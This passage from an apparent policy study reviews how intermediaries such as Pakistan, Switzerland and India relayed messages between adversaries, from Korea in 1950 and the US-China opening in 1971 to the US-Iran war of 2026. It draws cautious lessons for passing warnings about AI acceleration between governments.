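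The clearest evidence that the channel affected this policy is Kissinger's conversation with Farland on May 7. Kissinger said he would tell Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, that Yahya must be kept afloat for six more months because "this is the only channel we have". He asked whether West Pakistan could hold on to the East. Farland said that in the long run it couldn't, and Kissinger answered that six months was all they needed. Farland then proposed using the delivery of Nixon's message as leverage to get some things done in East Pakistan. Kissinger told him to keep the two subjects separate, although he had just linked them himself when discussing money for Yahya.

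The dates also suggest a link between the channel and US policy towards Pakistan. On April 28, the day after Zhou's invitation arrived, Kissinger addressed a paper to Nixon on policy options for Pakistan. Nixon later wrote on it: "Don't squeeze Yahya at this time." Around noon on May 10, Kissinger gave Hilaly the reply for Zhou. That afternoon, Nixon told Hilaly and another Pakistani official that the United States would do nothing to embarrass Yahya.

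Historians disagree about how far the channel explains Washington's restraint towards Pakistan. Oldenburg (2024) presumes that an unfriendly gesture towards Pakistan would have put the secrecy of the opening at risk, but also cites Nixon's rapport with Yahya and the official argument that restraint preserved "leverage" with him. Gandhi adds Nixon's dislike of the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and Kissinger's taste for power politics. The State Department's Office of the Historian puts more weight on regional strategy, noting that the administration had already concluded that stability in South Asia required aid to Pakistan against a stronger India. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified records, considers the channel only part of the reason for Washington's silence and stresses that Nixon also wanted to show Beijing how the United States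 stood by its allies.

The need to protect the channel explains American support for Pakistan in the spring of 1971 much better than it explains support that winter. *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) describes how a direct secret channel in Paris largely replaced the Pakistani one after Kissinger's July trip. Yet Nixon and Kissinger supported Pakistan more strongly than ever in its war with India that December, when they sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal and discussed transferring fighter planes. They no longer needed Yahya to carry messages, so they must have had other reasons. The channel's influence was probably greatest between Zhou's invitation in late April and Kissinger's flight in July.

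Nobody knows whether Yahya would have stopped carrying messages if Washington had criticised him. He had reasons to continue, since the role brought him American goodwill and help with loans. The White House had also made itself more dependent on him than it needed to be. In a note on May 10, three days after Kissinger called Yahya the only channel, it told the Chinese that they must use no other, to preserve secrecy. With a second route already open, Washington could have protested about East Pakistan at less risk.

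### An invitation is easier to carry

Pakistan didn't have to persuade either government to talk, because both wanted the exchange to succeed. Burr cites the historian Chen Jian's account that Mao asked four marshals to study world politics in 1969, and that two of them proposed playing "the card of the United States" against Moscow. By the time Nixon's offer reached Zhou through Yahya, Zhou's own diplomats had already welcomed the same proposal in Warsaw.

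An invitation is also easy to test. If Zhou's message had been false, Kissinger would have found out when he tried to arrange the flight, and suffered some embarrassment. The receiver of an AI acceleration warning has no similar way to check the pace of a foreign laboratory's research. A warning may also be unwelcome, like the one India relayed in 1950. The Pakistani case is therefore good evidence about procedure and secrecy, but weak evidence that a receiver will believe bad news because a friend delivers it.

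One message contained news that Beijing had reason to dislike. On May 20, 1971, Nixon announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would concentrate on an agreement to limit anti-ballistic missiles. The White House sent the text to Zhou through Yahya the same day, with a promise to make no agreement directed against China and an offer to discuss the subject at the secret meeting. Zhou acknowledged the message nine days later and kept planning the visit. Because the announcement was already public, Yahya didn't have to convince him that it was true. Zhou had to judge only the promise, and he could wait to do that until he met Kissinger.

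## What have intermediaries done between the United States and Iran?

The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in April 1980, five months after students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Several countries have carried messages between the two governments since then. Switzerland has done so officially for more than four decades and has mostly just delivered the messages. Pakistan, which had been a go-between for the United States and China in 1971, also helped shape the terms it carried in the war that began on February 28, 2026.

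### What the Swiss mandate covers

Switzerland has been the protecting power for the United States in Iran since May 21, 1980. Much of the work is consular. The Swiss Embassy in Tehran's page for American citizens, *Foreign Interests Section*, lists emergency money, help for detained Americans, checks on people's welfare and the payment of Social Security benefits. The section cannot grant visas. Roland Büchel, a Swiss member of parliament quoted in Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran*, thinks the mandate is overrated because it consists mostly of such services.

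Switzerland's mandate is only to represent the United States in Iran. Pakistan represents Iran in the United States, and its embassy in Washington has housed an Iranian interests section since 1992. However, the Swiss message channel "operates in both directions", the Swiss foreign ministry told Reuters two days after the war began (Farge, 2026, *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*).

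The Swiss deliver Washington's official messages to Tehran, occasionally with some explanation of the context. Mavris adds in *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* that outsiders don't know what these explanations contain, because the foreign ministry says almost nothing about how the channel works. This matters because a diplomat who explains a message has begun to interpret it, and the receiver may remember the explanation better than the text. Laurent Goetschel, who directs the research institute Swisspeace, nevertheless told Mavris that Switzerland is "essentially a postman". By this account, it has mediated only occasionally, on narrow matters such as prisoner exchanges.

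### After the killing of Soleimani

On January 3, 2020, an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's military operations abroad. Within hours, the Trump administration sent Iran a message urging it not to escalate. According to American press reports that month, the message went as an encrypted fax to a sealed room in the Swiss embassy in Tehran. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, who responded angrily. More messages followed over the next few days, and officials on both sides described them as calmer than the two governments' public statements.

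On January 8, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It then told Washington through the Swiss that its retaliation was over, and the message arrived within minutes. Trump did not strike back. No Americans died in the attack, although doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than a hundred soldiers.

It is unclear how much the Swiss contributed to this restraint. Zarif also announced on Twitter that Iran had "concluded" its response, so Trump's advisers could have learned the main point without the Swiss fax. The absence of deaths probably mattered more than either message. But because of the fax, the White House did not have to decide, with little time, whether a tweet was official policy.

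The exchange also showed that a discreet intermediary cannot stop the receiver from publishing a message, or its own version of one. The Swiss kept quiet, but a commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state television that Washington had asked for any revenge to be proportionate.

### The fax of May 2003

In 2003, another Swiss ambassador, Tim Guldimann, went well beyond delivering a text. On May 4, less than a month after American troops took Baghdad, he faxed the State Department an unsigned outline of a general settlement between the United States and Iran. Iran would open its nuclear programme to full inspection, act against al-Qaeda, help stabilise Iraq and end its material support for armed Palestinian groups. The United States would lift sanctions, stop trying to change Iran's government and accept that Iran had legitimate security interests.

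Guldimann explained in a covering letter that the first draft had come out of a conversation he had with Sadegh Kharrazi, Iran's ambassador in Paris and a nephew of the foreign minister. Kharrazi had then discussed the draft with the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and reported that Khamenei agreed with 85 to 90 per cent of it.

Officials in Washington had reason to wonder whose proposal they were reading. It was unsigned, and the Swiss ambassador, Guldimann, had helped to write it. Khamenei's approval was partial and reached them third-hand, and the letter did not identify the 10 or 15 per cent he disliked. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said that American officials suspected Guldimann of adding something of his own, and that the fax did not match what Iranians were telling them in other meetings. Washington never answered the proposal and complained to the Swiss government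 that its ambassador had exceeded his role.

Guldimann could offer only his own impression that the Iranian leadership was serious. Zhou Enlai had avoided this problem in 1970 by naming the leaders he spoke for and sending his message through a head of state.

Some former officials believe the United States missed a real opportunity. The best known is Flynt Leverett, who had advised the White House on the Middle East. Reasonable doubts about who wrote the text don't fully explain why the United States didn't reply. With little effort, the State Department could have asked Khamenei's office, through the same embassy, to confirm the text. Many people in the administration opposed any bargain with Tehran in the spring of 2003, and the doubts about authorship gave them a convenient reason not to ask.

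### An embassy without staff

Swiss consular officials told Mavris that the Swiss had no advance warning of the American and Israeli attack of February 2026. Four Swiss employees left Tehran on March 3. On March 11 the ambassador, Olivier Bangerter, and his last five Swiss staff members left Iran by land, and the Swiss foreign ministry temporarily closed the embassy.

The ministry said in its announcement (FDFA, 2026) that the line between Washington and Tehran would stay open and that Switzerland could exercise the mandate from anywhere. The embassy's interests section reopened on May 3, after nearly eight weeks. While it was closed, the Swiss could still have passed messages by telephone or through the Iranian embassy in Bern, but no Swiss ambassador could hand Iran's foreign minister a paper and watch him read it, as Leitner had done.

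The closure shows that the legal mandate can continue without a building. It is unclear whether the channel was useful in those weeks, because neither government has disclosed what it sent through it. Some Swiss politicians want to give up the mandate because they think it has made Switzerland too soft on Tehran to be neutral. Others call it unnecessary in a war. By late March, Washington was sending its main peace proposal through Pakistan.

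### How Pakistan became the main intermediary

Oman had hosted talks between the United States and Iran in the weeks before the war, and the two sides had also held indirect talks in Geneva, but the bombing began anyway. No Omani mistake is known to have caused this, but a channel that had just failed to prevent a war was a poor choice for new talks. Tehran also had reason to fear that they would serve as cover for another attack.

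Qatar faced a more direct difficulty. Iran retaliated with missile strikes on several Gulf countries, including Qatar, which made it awkward for Qatar to carry Iran's proposals. Some Gulf governments did not want anyone to mediate and "wanted Trump to finish the job", according to a source in *One message tipped the scales* (Yousaf, 2026), which draws on anonymous Pakistani officials.

Pakistan was already in contact with both sides. Yousaf's sources say that it opened a discreet channel after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 and later gave Washington a draft deal in which Iran would promise not to seek nuclear weapons and the United States would lift sanctions. Those talks failed when Washington asked to include Iran's ballistic missiles. Days before the 2026 war, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, and its army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, asked to meet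 Khamenei. The Iranians welcomed the effort but declined the meeting for security reasons, and Khamenei died in an airstrike on February 28. Pakistani officials have an obvious interest in making their role look good, and there is no American or Iranian account to compare with theirs.

Munir's relationship with Trump was probably Pakistan's biggest advantage. Trump received him at the White House in June 2025, the first time an American president had hosted a Pakistani army chief without the country's political leaders. Pakistan then nominated Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize and signed agreements on oil and with a cryptocurrency firm that Trump had co-founded, according to Kurlantzick's *How Pakistan Became the Iran War’s Unlikely Peace Negotiator*. As in 1971, the White House favoured a Pakistani military strongman and showed little interest in how he governed.

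American and Iranian foreign ministers negotiated face to face over the 2015 nuclear agreement, after Oman had hosted secret direct meetings that prepared the way for it. Kurlantzick therefore goes too far in also crediting Pakistan with doing what others had failed to do for nearly five decades, which was to produce direct talks between Washington and Tehran.

Pakistan had its own stake in the outcome. It borders Iran and had signed a mutual defence pact with Saudi Arabia in September 2025, so a longer war might have forced it to take sides. This gave it a strong reason to work hard for a ceasefire, and perhaps also to accept an unclear one.

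### Fifteen points and a deadline

On March 26, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed for the first time that his country was relaying messages, including a 15-point American proposal. Arab News' *Pakistan confirms mediating US-Iran talks as 15-point proposal under review* (2026) adds that Turkey and Egypt supported the effort. Iranian officials denied that they were negotiating but acknowledged that "friendly countries" were conveying messages.

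Pakistan delivered the proposal, but Iran did not trust it. A senior Iranian official called the terms "excessive" and the offer of talks "a ploy". According to Axios' *White House downplays reports Iran rejected Trump peace proposal* (2026), Iran had told the mediators that it suspected a ruse because the United States was sending thousands of troops to the region at the same time.

Pakistan did other things beyond carrying messages. According to a Pakistani source quoted by Arab News, it persuaded Israel to take Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, off a list of targets. If so, it protected two of the people who would have to read the messages. Yousaf reports that planned meetings in Islamabad twice fell through. After Iranian strikes on Saudi petrochemical plants, Pakistan condemned Iran in public and warned it privately that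 losing the chance for diplomacy would be catastrophic. Pakistani officials believe this pressure changed Iran's mind.

Pakistan gave each side a way to agree to a ceasefire without appearing to yield to the other, but it did not create the pressure to agree. Trump had given Iran until 8 p.m. Washington time on April 7 to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil travels, and had threatened to destroy Iranian infrastructure if it did not. He also said that China had persuaded Iran to negotiate, and Iranian officials confirmed this, according to *The United States and Iran Have Agreed to a Two-Week Ceasefire* (Young, 2026).

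That afternoon, Sharif posted a public appeal on X. He asked Trump to extend the deadline by two weeks, asked Iran to open the strait for the same period, and urged all warring parties to observe "a ceasefire everywhere". Mediaite's *Pakistan PM’s X Post Laying Groundwork for Ceasefire Shows Extremely Odd Edit* noted that the post first appeared under the heading "Draft – Pakistan's PM Message on X", which he removed within a minute. According to NewsX, the New York Times then reported that the White House had seen and approved the text in advance, though Trump had not written it. Clearing the text with Washington made an American acceptance almost certain, but Pakistan had presented the appeal as its own, and an Iranian who later learned of the approval could fairly wonder whether Pakistan was acting for the United States.

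### Did the ceasefire include Lebanon?

Israel was fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Iran had insisted that any arrangement cover that fighting too. When Sharif announced the agreement on the night of April 7, he said it took effect immediately and included "Lebanon and elsewhere". Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, replied that it did not include Lebanon.

The next day Israel carried out its largest attack on Lebanon since the start of that round of fighting. Lebanon's health ministry counted 182 dead, and its civil defence service counted 254. Trump called Lebanon a "separate skirmish". Iran halted traffic through the strait again and threatened to leave the ceasefire less than a day after accepting it. Qalibaf listed the attacks as a violation of the ceasefire's first clause and cited Pakistan's confirmation as proof, according to *US says Lebanon not part of ceasefire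 deal, Iran says it is* (Berry, Rahn and colleagues, 2026).

Vice President JD Vance blamed a "legitimate misunderstanding", saying that the Iranians thought the ceasefire covered Lebanon but the United States had never said so. His explanation leaves out Sharif, who had been exchanging messages with both governments and had also announced that the ceasefire covered Lebanon. If there was a misunderstanding, Pakistan either shared it or caused it.

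Pakistan may have caused it. A mediator who knows that one side will refuse a deal without Lebanon, and who has hours left before a bombing campaign, has a motive to promise more than the other side has agreed to. But no published evidence shows that Sharif or Munir did this, and doing it in a public post that the White House was certain to read would have been reckless.

CBS News, citing several diplomatic sources, reported instead that Trump had agreed to include Lebanon and that the American position changed after he spoke to Netanyahu by telephone. A White House official also told CBS that Israel had accepted the Pakistani-mediated terms on the day they took effect, according to *CBS*, Ynet's summary of the broadcaster's report. On this account, Pakistan reported the terms correctly and the United States then withdrew one of them.

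CNN reported that Netanyahu had urged Trump to leave Lebanon out of the ceasefire in a conversation before Trump announced it, according to ARY News' *Trump Netanyahu tense call before Israel announces peace talks with Lebanon*. If CBS and CNN mean the same call, Washington may have dropped Lebanon just before the announcement without telling Sharif, who then published an outdated term. If CBS means a later call, Washington changed its position after accepting the deal. Pakistan would not be at fault in either case, but the first could happen to any intermediary in a hurry.

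The parties may also have left the terms vague on purpose. Sharif's afternoon appeal, which the White House approved, used the phrase "a ceasefire everywhere". That could easily cover Lebanon, but it could also be read as a general appeal for peace. The White House is not known to have approved the night announcement that named Lebanon. A vague phrase let both sides stop shooting before the 8 p.m. deadline, and a precise one would have been harder to agree on in time.

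The explanation that best fits the published facts is that the terms were vague and Washington then changed its position. That would explain Sharif's confidence, Iran's anger and the White House's insistence that it had promised nothing. The case is not strong, though, because it relies on anonymous diplomats who may include the mediators, and neither government has published an agreed text.

Trump repaired part of the damage by pressing Netanyahu to negotiate with Lebanon and announcing a separate ten-day ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon on April 16. Axios' *Trump announces 10-day ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon* (2026) traces the ceasefire to a series of calls by Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. But in June Iran was still demanding that a final deal stop the fighting in Lebanon, according to CBS News' *Israel and Lebanon agree to renew ceasefire if Hezbollah cuts off attacks*.

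### Ten points in several versions

The two sides also disagreed about which document to base their talks on. Trump said that Iran had sent a ten-point proposal that was "a workable basis on which to negotiate". Iran then published a ten-point plan whose demands included the withdrawal of American forces from the Middle East, payment for war damage and continued Iranian control over the strait. American officials replied that Trump had meant a different text.

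Vance said that he had seen at least three versions. He said the Americans threw the first "in the garbage", and he guessed that ChatGPT had written it. NDTV reports that Iran had sent this version to Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner. The second was "much more reasonable" and came out of exchanges among the Americans, Pakistanis and Iranians, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Trump had praised this second version. A third was also circulating.

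Language differences added to the confusion. Fortune (2026) reported that Iran released a series of plans with small differences that often seemed to depend on whether the text was in English or Farsi. A larger difference concerned enrichment, which was among the main subjects in dispute. The Farsi version contained the phrase "acceptance of enrichment", meaning Iran's right to enrich uranium, but the English versions did not, according to Associated Press' *Iran includes ‘acceptance of enrichment’ in Farsi version of its ceasefire plan* (2026).

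Some of the differences between versions of the plan have an innocent explanation, since negotiators normally go through several drafts and early ones leak. Iran's government may also have written the Farsi text to assure Iranians that it had conceded nothing, while offering Washington something milder in private. The White House likewise had a domestic reason to describe the private text as a retreat by Iran. Pakistan probably did not create the different versions, but it helped produce the one that counted. It has not published that text, so outsiders cannot check either government's description.

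### From April to December 2026

Vance led an American delegation to Islamabad on April 11 for direct talks with Iranian officials. The talks lasted a day and did not produce a settlement. Ahmad (2026), in *The Pakistani General Running Washington’s Backchannel to Tehran*, credits Munir with helping to extend the ceasefire and with keeping the two sides in communication when both were pulling back. The negotiations were still stuck in May, when Munir flew to Tehran. An American official told Axios that drafts were "going back and forth every day" without much progress, according to *Pakistani field marshal in Tehran to try to seal U.S.-Iran deal*.

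Qatar had meanwhile returned as an intermediary, despite an earlier Iranian attack on it. It sent a delegation to Tehran during Munir's visit, and by June it had an outsized role behind the scenes while Pakistan remained the public broker, according to Ghanem and Hendawi (2026) in *Hit by Tehran during war, Qatar quietly aids US-Iran diplomacy*. Sayeed, Mills and colleagues (2026) reported in *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say* that Pakistani sources described weeks of competing drafts and obstacles that shifted within days, before a Qatari push helped secure a preliminary deal.

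Multiple texts were a problem again. El Wardany and Shahla (2026) found in *Iran pushes differing versions of deal as U.S. sticks to timeline* that Iran circulated at least three versions of the June agreement. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in mid-June, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a lasting settlement. On June 21 their delegations met with Pakistani and Qatari mediators at the Bürgenstock hotel complex above Lake Lucerne, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mediators hail ‘progress’ in US-Iran talks*. Switzerland, the formal carrier of messages between the two governments, provided the venue. The agreement collapsed within weeks and the fighting resumed.

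In September Iran offered a plan to end hostilities and reopen the strait within seven days. Trump told reporters on September 26 that he had rejected it. According to The Straits Times' *US, Iran separately talk with mediators in latest bid to end war* (2026), Araghchi answered that the mediators had not formally conveyed a rejection and that Iran was waiting for Washington's definitive position. Associated Press' *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal* (2026) reported that the United States had not officially rejected the plan and that Trump's remarks may have been a bargaining tactic. After months of contradictory public statements, Iran was treating what the mediators conveyed as the real American answer.

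Qatar led the next attempt. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Qatar Says Remains ‘Hopeful’ of a US-Iran Deal* (2026) states that Iran welcomed negotiations in late October, after reports of a draft mediated by Qatar, and that both governments were reviewing proposals from Qatar and other mediators on November 3. Euronews' *Qatar sees 'hope' for US-Iran deal as proposals exchanged in real time* (2026) describes an exchange without the courier delays that slowed Yahya Khan's messages in 1971, but the faster exchange did not bring an agreement.

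At the start of December, Trump announced that he was no longer pursuing a deal. On December 4 Sharif used a summit in Tehran to invite both governments to Islamabad again and offered "honest and sincere mediation". *Pakistan renews mediation offer, invites US and Iran to talks* (Benari, 2026) reports that on the same day Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated that the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. The American naval blockade of Iran also continues. Mediation has produced two ceasefires in nine months but no lasting peace. The mediators don't deserve most of the blame for that, because Washington and Tehran have understood each other's main demands well enough since the spring and have refused to accept them.

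### Delivering a text and shaping one

In January 2020 both governments knew what they wanted to say and mainly feared being misread, so the Swiss only had to deliver their messages quickly and unchanged. The April 2026 ceasefire required more than relaying messages, because Washington's 15 points and Iran's initial ten were too far apart. Pakistan helped draft a compromise text and pressed Tehran to accept it, but a day later the parties disagreed about what they had accepted.

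Once Sharif had announced the terms, he also became a witness to what they were. Qalibaf cited his statement against Washington, and Vance could defend the American position only by implying that Sharif was wrong. An intermediary that only carries messages is seldom drawn into such a dispute, because it can hand over its copy of the text and has no opinion about what the text means.

A country's usual role does not reliably predict what it will do in a particular case. Switzerland usually just carries messages between the United States and Iran, but its ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, helped write the one he delivered. The State Department could not tell his words from Iran's, so it discounted both.

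When relaying an AI acceleration warning, a mediator who badly wants an agreement might tell the receiver that the sender is ready to limit the pace of development, even though the sender is only considering it.

In April 2026, either Washington or Tehran could have guarded against this by using the Swiss line, which was officially open, to send the other the exact terms it believed it had accepted. Kissinger had a similar check in 1971, when he could compare Pakistan's message with Romania's. There is no public sign that Washington or Tehran did this. They may have preferred not to, because comparing texts on the evening of April 7 could have ended the ceasefire before it began.

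## What happened when the relayed message was a warning?

Early on October 3, 1950, Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would act if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea. He meant the message for the United States, which did not recognise his government. North Korea had invaded the South in June, and an American-led United Nations force had since driven its army back to the parallel. The warning reached Washington the same day. American troops crossed in strength on October 9, Chinese armies attacked on October 25, and a much larger Chinese offensive in late November drove the UN force out of the North.

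Zhou's warning failed even though it was accurate and arrived six days before the Americans crossed the 38th parallel. Heeding it would have required a winning army to stop, whereas the messages Pakistan carried for him twenty years later offered something both governments wanted.

### From Beijing to Washington

A Chinese official came to Panikkar's residence at midnight and asked him to see Zhou at once. Zhou apologised for the hour, served tea and appeared calm. Panikkar cabled Delhi at 1:30 a.m., according to Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal*, an extract from Narayani Basu's biography of him. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru informed London and Washington. Panikkar also told the British envoy in Beijing, John Hutchison, whose report reached the American embassy in London through the Foreign Office.

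*Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records Zhou's own words. He said that if American troops crossed the parallel to widen the war, China could not sit by, and added *women yao guan*, which means roughly "we will deal with it". In the archive's English summary, China would "take charge of the issue". The verb *guan* can mean anything from taking an interest to taking over, and Zhou did not mention sending soldiers. Panikkar pressed him to explain his call to keep the Korean conflict local, but the transcript does not show him asking what *guan* would involve.

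The wording then changed on the way to Washington. An editors' note to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Penfield) to the Secretary of State* (Penfield, 1951) summarises the London embassy's October 3 report. Two days later, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950) gave American posts abroad a fuller version.

| Version | Whose crossing would count | What China would do |
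|---|---|---|
| Chinese transcript | American troops | "deal with it" (*guan*) |
| Panikkar's later account | "the Americans" | be "forced to intervene" |
| Editors' summary of the London telegram | UN forces | send troops into North Korea |
| State Department circular | American forces, but not South Koreans alone | send troops to help defend North Korea |

The threat became more specific as it was relayed, though one might expect it to become vaguer. Panikkar may have heard more than the transcript records, or someone who passed the message on may have spelled out its obvious meaning.

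The transcript suggests an exemption for South Korean troops but doesn't state one. Zhou's threat mentions only American troops. When Panikkar says that South Koreans have reportedly crossed, Zhou answers that another report doesn't make clear whether the soldiers were South Korean or American. Panikkar wrote in his memoirs that Zhou had told him the South Koreans did not matter, so the exemption probably came from Zhou. The transcript is from a selection of Zhou's papers published in Beijing in 1990, and the editors may have cut the remark.

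The exemption mattered because South Korean soldiers had crossed on October 1, under the same UN command as the Americans. An official who read only that "UN forces" must stay out would have concluded that it was too late to meet China's condition, while one who knew of the exemption could have proposed sending the South Koreans on alone. That proposal would have been plausible, since the State Department had suggested in late September that mainly South Korean and other Asian troops should occupy the North. But Webb's circular shows that Washington knew of the exemption by October 5, four days before the Americans crossed, so the exemption's absence from another version can't explain what happened.

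The vagueness of Zhou's warning did more harm in London. Field Marshal William Slim, the head of the British army, had feared since July that an advance would bring China into the war, but British intelligence dismissed the warning as not specific enough.

### Doubts about Panikkar

President Truman wrote in his memoirs that Panikkar had "played the game of the Chinese Communists fairly regularly". Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed the warning as the empty talk of a "Panicky Panikkar". Walter McConaughy, a former American consul general in Shanghai, advised treating Panikkar's dispatches with great skepticism.

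Only some of this was prejudice. Panikkar's deputy, T. N. Kaul, recalled that he enjoyed sending Western diplomats "off the trail" when they came to him for news of his talks with Zhou. Panikkar had also reported in September that China planned no immediate military action against Tibet, and Chinese troops marched in on October 7. The invasion came too late to affect the first American reactions to the Korean warning. But Panikkar seems to have reported Zhou's words accurately both times, and only one of the messages was true, which shows the limits of a faithful messenger.

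Washington had itself used Panikkar as a channel in mid-September, when the State Department asked India to caution China against entering the war. Henderson (1950) reported in *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* that Girja Bajpai, the senior official in India's foreign ministry, agreed to instruct Panikkar at once and thought the advice would work better as India's own view. On September 25, US Army intelligence received Panikkar's answer that China itself would not intervene (Thompson, *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*), but eight days later he was delivering the opposite message.

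Panikkar had a good explanation for the change. MacArthur had landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon on September 15 and was about to retake Seoul, so China faced a new situation. Panikkar told Zhou that he had cabled Delhi on September 26 to say that the consequences of an American crossing would be unpredictable. It is unclear whether any American saw that cable, and Panikkar looked unreliable to any official in Washington who hadn't.

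India's policy gave Washington another reason for suspicion. Nehru wanted the Americans to halt regardless of what China intended, so the warning suited him. On October 5 Henderson complained to Acheson about Nehru's "systematic undermining of US prestige". The next day Henderson reported that Nehru was considering a plan in which the North Koreans would lay down their arms, UN troops from countries that had not fought would occupy all of Korea, and the Koreans would vote on their future government. A state that relays a threat and has its own peace plan to offer invites the suspicion that it has exaggerated the threat, though nobody has produced evidence that India did so.

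Korean War Online's *The Invasion of North Korea*, a chapter from the US Army's official history, adds reasons for disbelief that had nothing to do with India. China had not carried out its earlier threats. A UN General Assembly committee was due to vote on October 4 on a resolution that would implicitly approve the advance, and Truman thought Zhou might be trying to blackmail the UN. American officials also assumed that China would not reveal its intentions if it were serious. This last argument is weak because it would discredit every warning, whoever carried it, and because a government that wants to deter an attack has to announce what it will do.

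### How Washington checked the warning

Webb sent the circular of October 5 to twelve American posts, from Stockholm to Rangoon, asking for any information on Chinese or Soviet intentions and telling them not to reveal the source. Butterworth (1950) reported in *The Ambassador in Sweden (Butterworth) to the Secretary of State* that the Swedish foreign ministry had heard nothing from its embassy in Beijing. The ministry added that the only diplomat there who seemed to have more than formal relations with the Chinese was India's representative, whom Washington distrusted.

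Washington already had other evidence. Vanderpool's *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*, an article in the journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a message intercepted on its way out of Beijing on September 25. The writer had talked to Zhou and believed China would intervene if UN forces crossed the parallel. The NSA has blacked out the writer's name, so it could be Panikkar, who had seen Zhou on September 21. Vanderpool also writes that Zhou gave the Dutch envoy the same warning on October 3. This is better corroboration because it came through someone other than Panikkar, and nobody suspected the Netherlands, an American ally in NATO, of communist sympathies.

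The intelligence agencies were not persuaded by Zhou's warnings, which they thought might be an attempt to frighten the UN off through intermediaries. They knew from intercepted messages that a major Chinese headquarters had moved to the Korean border in August, and on September 22 they had agreed that China could enter Korea "with little advance notice". But when China did nothing after the Inchon landing, they concluded that it had missed its chance. One committee attributed railway jams in eastern China to a wreck on the line, although the CIA read them as a sign of troops heading north. On October 5 another committee judged intervention less likely than before.

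In January 1971, Henry Kissinger doubted that the words Pakistan had brought were really Zhou's, and a second intermediary settled the matter. In 1950, the agencies were mainly asking whether Zhou was bluffing. A second intermediary could not answer that question, because a Dutch envoy who heard the same statement as an Indian envoy could confirm that Zhou had made it, but neither could show that he would act on it.

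### Would Washington have stopped for anyone?

There is a good case that the messenger hardly mattered. Zhou had already warned in a public speech that China would not stand by if imperialists invaded its neighbour. Hong Kong's China Mail printed the warning in *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950), the day before Zhou sent for Panikkar. The Chinese foreign ministry issued another blunt public statement in the days after the Americans crossed the parallel, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*. These warnings, made without an intermediary, did not stop the advance. MacArthur had also issued his orders for the attack on October 2.

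Some American officials thought giving way would itself be dangerous. On October 6, Henderson told Bajpai that hesitation in the face of Chinese threats might encourage China to intervene. Someone who reasons this way won't necessarily stop because a warning is more believable. A government that thinks it is in a race to build advanced AI could reason the same way about an AI acceleration warning, and speed up.

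The evidence on the other side starts with MacArthur's instructions. On September 27 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had allowed him to operate north of the parallel only if no major Chinese or Soviet forces had entered North Korea, neither government had announced that it would send them, and neither had threatened to oppose him there. Zhou's message was such a threat, so the order would have required Washington to reconsider if it had treated the message as genuine. But on September 29 Defense Secretary George Marshall told MacArthur to feel unhampered in going north, and on October 9 the Joint Chiefs told him to keep fighting even against major Chinese units if he had a reasonable chance of success.

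Officials in Washington were also divided. The head of the State Department's China desk thought the warning was unlikely to be a bluff. Truman was worried enough to fly to Wake Island on October 15 and ask MacArthur about the chances of Chinese intervention. MacArthur replied, "Very little," and none of the senior officials present seems to have challenged him. Officials who took the threat seriously would have had a stronger argument if the warning had come from a trusted ally's envoy.

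A better messenger might have persuaded Washington to delay or to seriously discuss the South Korean exemption. It probably would not have stopped the advance, because Washington expected to win and thought China had missed its chance to intervene.

China's leaders were also less decided than Zhou's words implied. *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (Mao, 1950) shows that they were still discussing whether to send troops ten days after the warning, when they agreed to do so even without Soviet air support. Even a perfect intermediary could have told Washington only that Zhou seemed serious on October 3, because the leaders might still have changed their minds.

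### A sentence left out in Delhi

The Korean War also produced a documented case of an intermediary dropping part of a message. In January 1951, the United States was pressing the UN to condemn China as an aggressor. India's delegate, Benegal Rau, told the General Assembly that his government had learned "on highest authority" that condemnation would end any hope of a peaceful settlement. Washington wanted to know the basis for this claim, and Bajpai gave the American ambassador an account of a message from Zhou.

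On February 2 the ambassador, Henderson, asked again, and he reported the conversation the same day in *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* (1951). Bajpai sent for Panikkar's telegram and read parts of it aloud. Near the end he found a sentence he had not passed on, in which Zhou said that China could not accept a conference proposal if the UN combined it with a condemnation.

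By then the Assembly had adopted a resolution that both condemned China and provided for a Good Offices Committee to seek a settlement. Zhou announced on February 2 that China would have nothing to do with the committee, as the missing sentence had implied.

Bajpai probably overlooked the sentence, since he readily had the telegram fetched and read it out. Rau's version was also misleading, because he reported a refusal of one particular combination as the end of all hope. An American diplomat with Zhou's exact words might have suggested delaying the condemnation until China had answered the offer of talks. Washington probably would not have agreed, but it never had to consider the choice in those terms. A written copy of the telegram would have avoided both errors, and any carrier could have supplied one.

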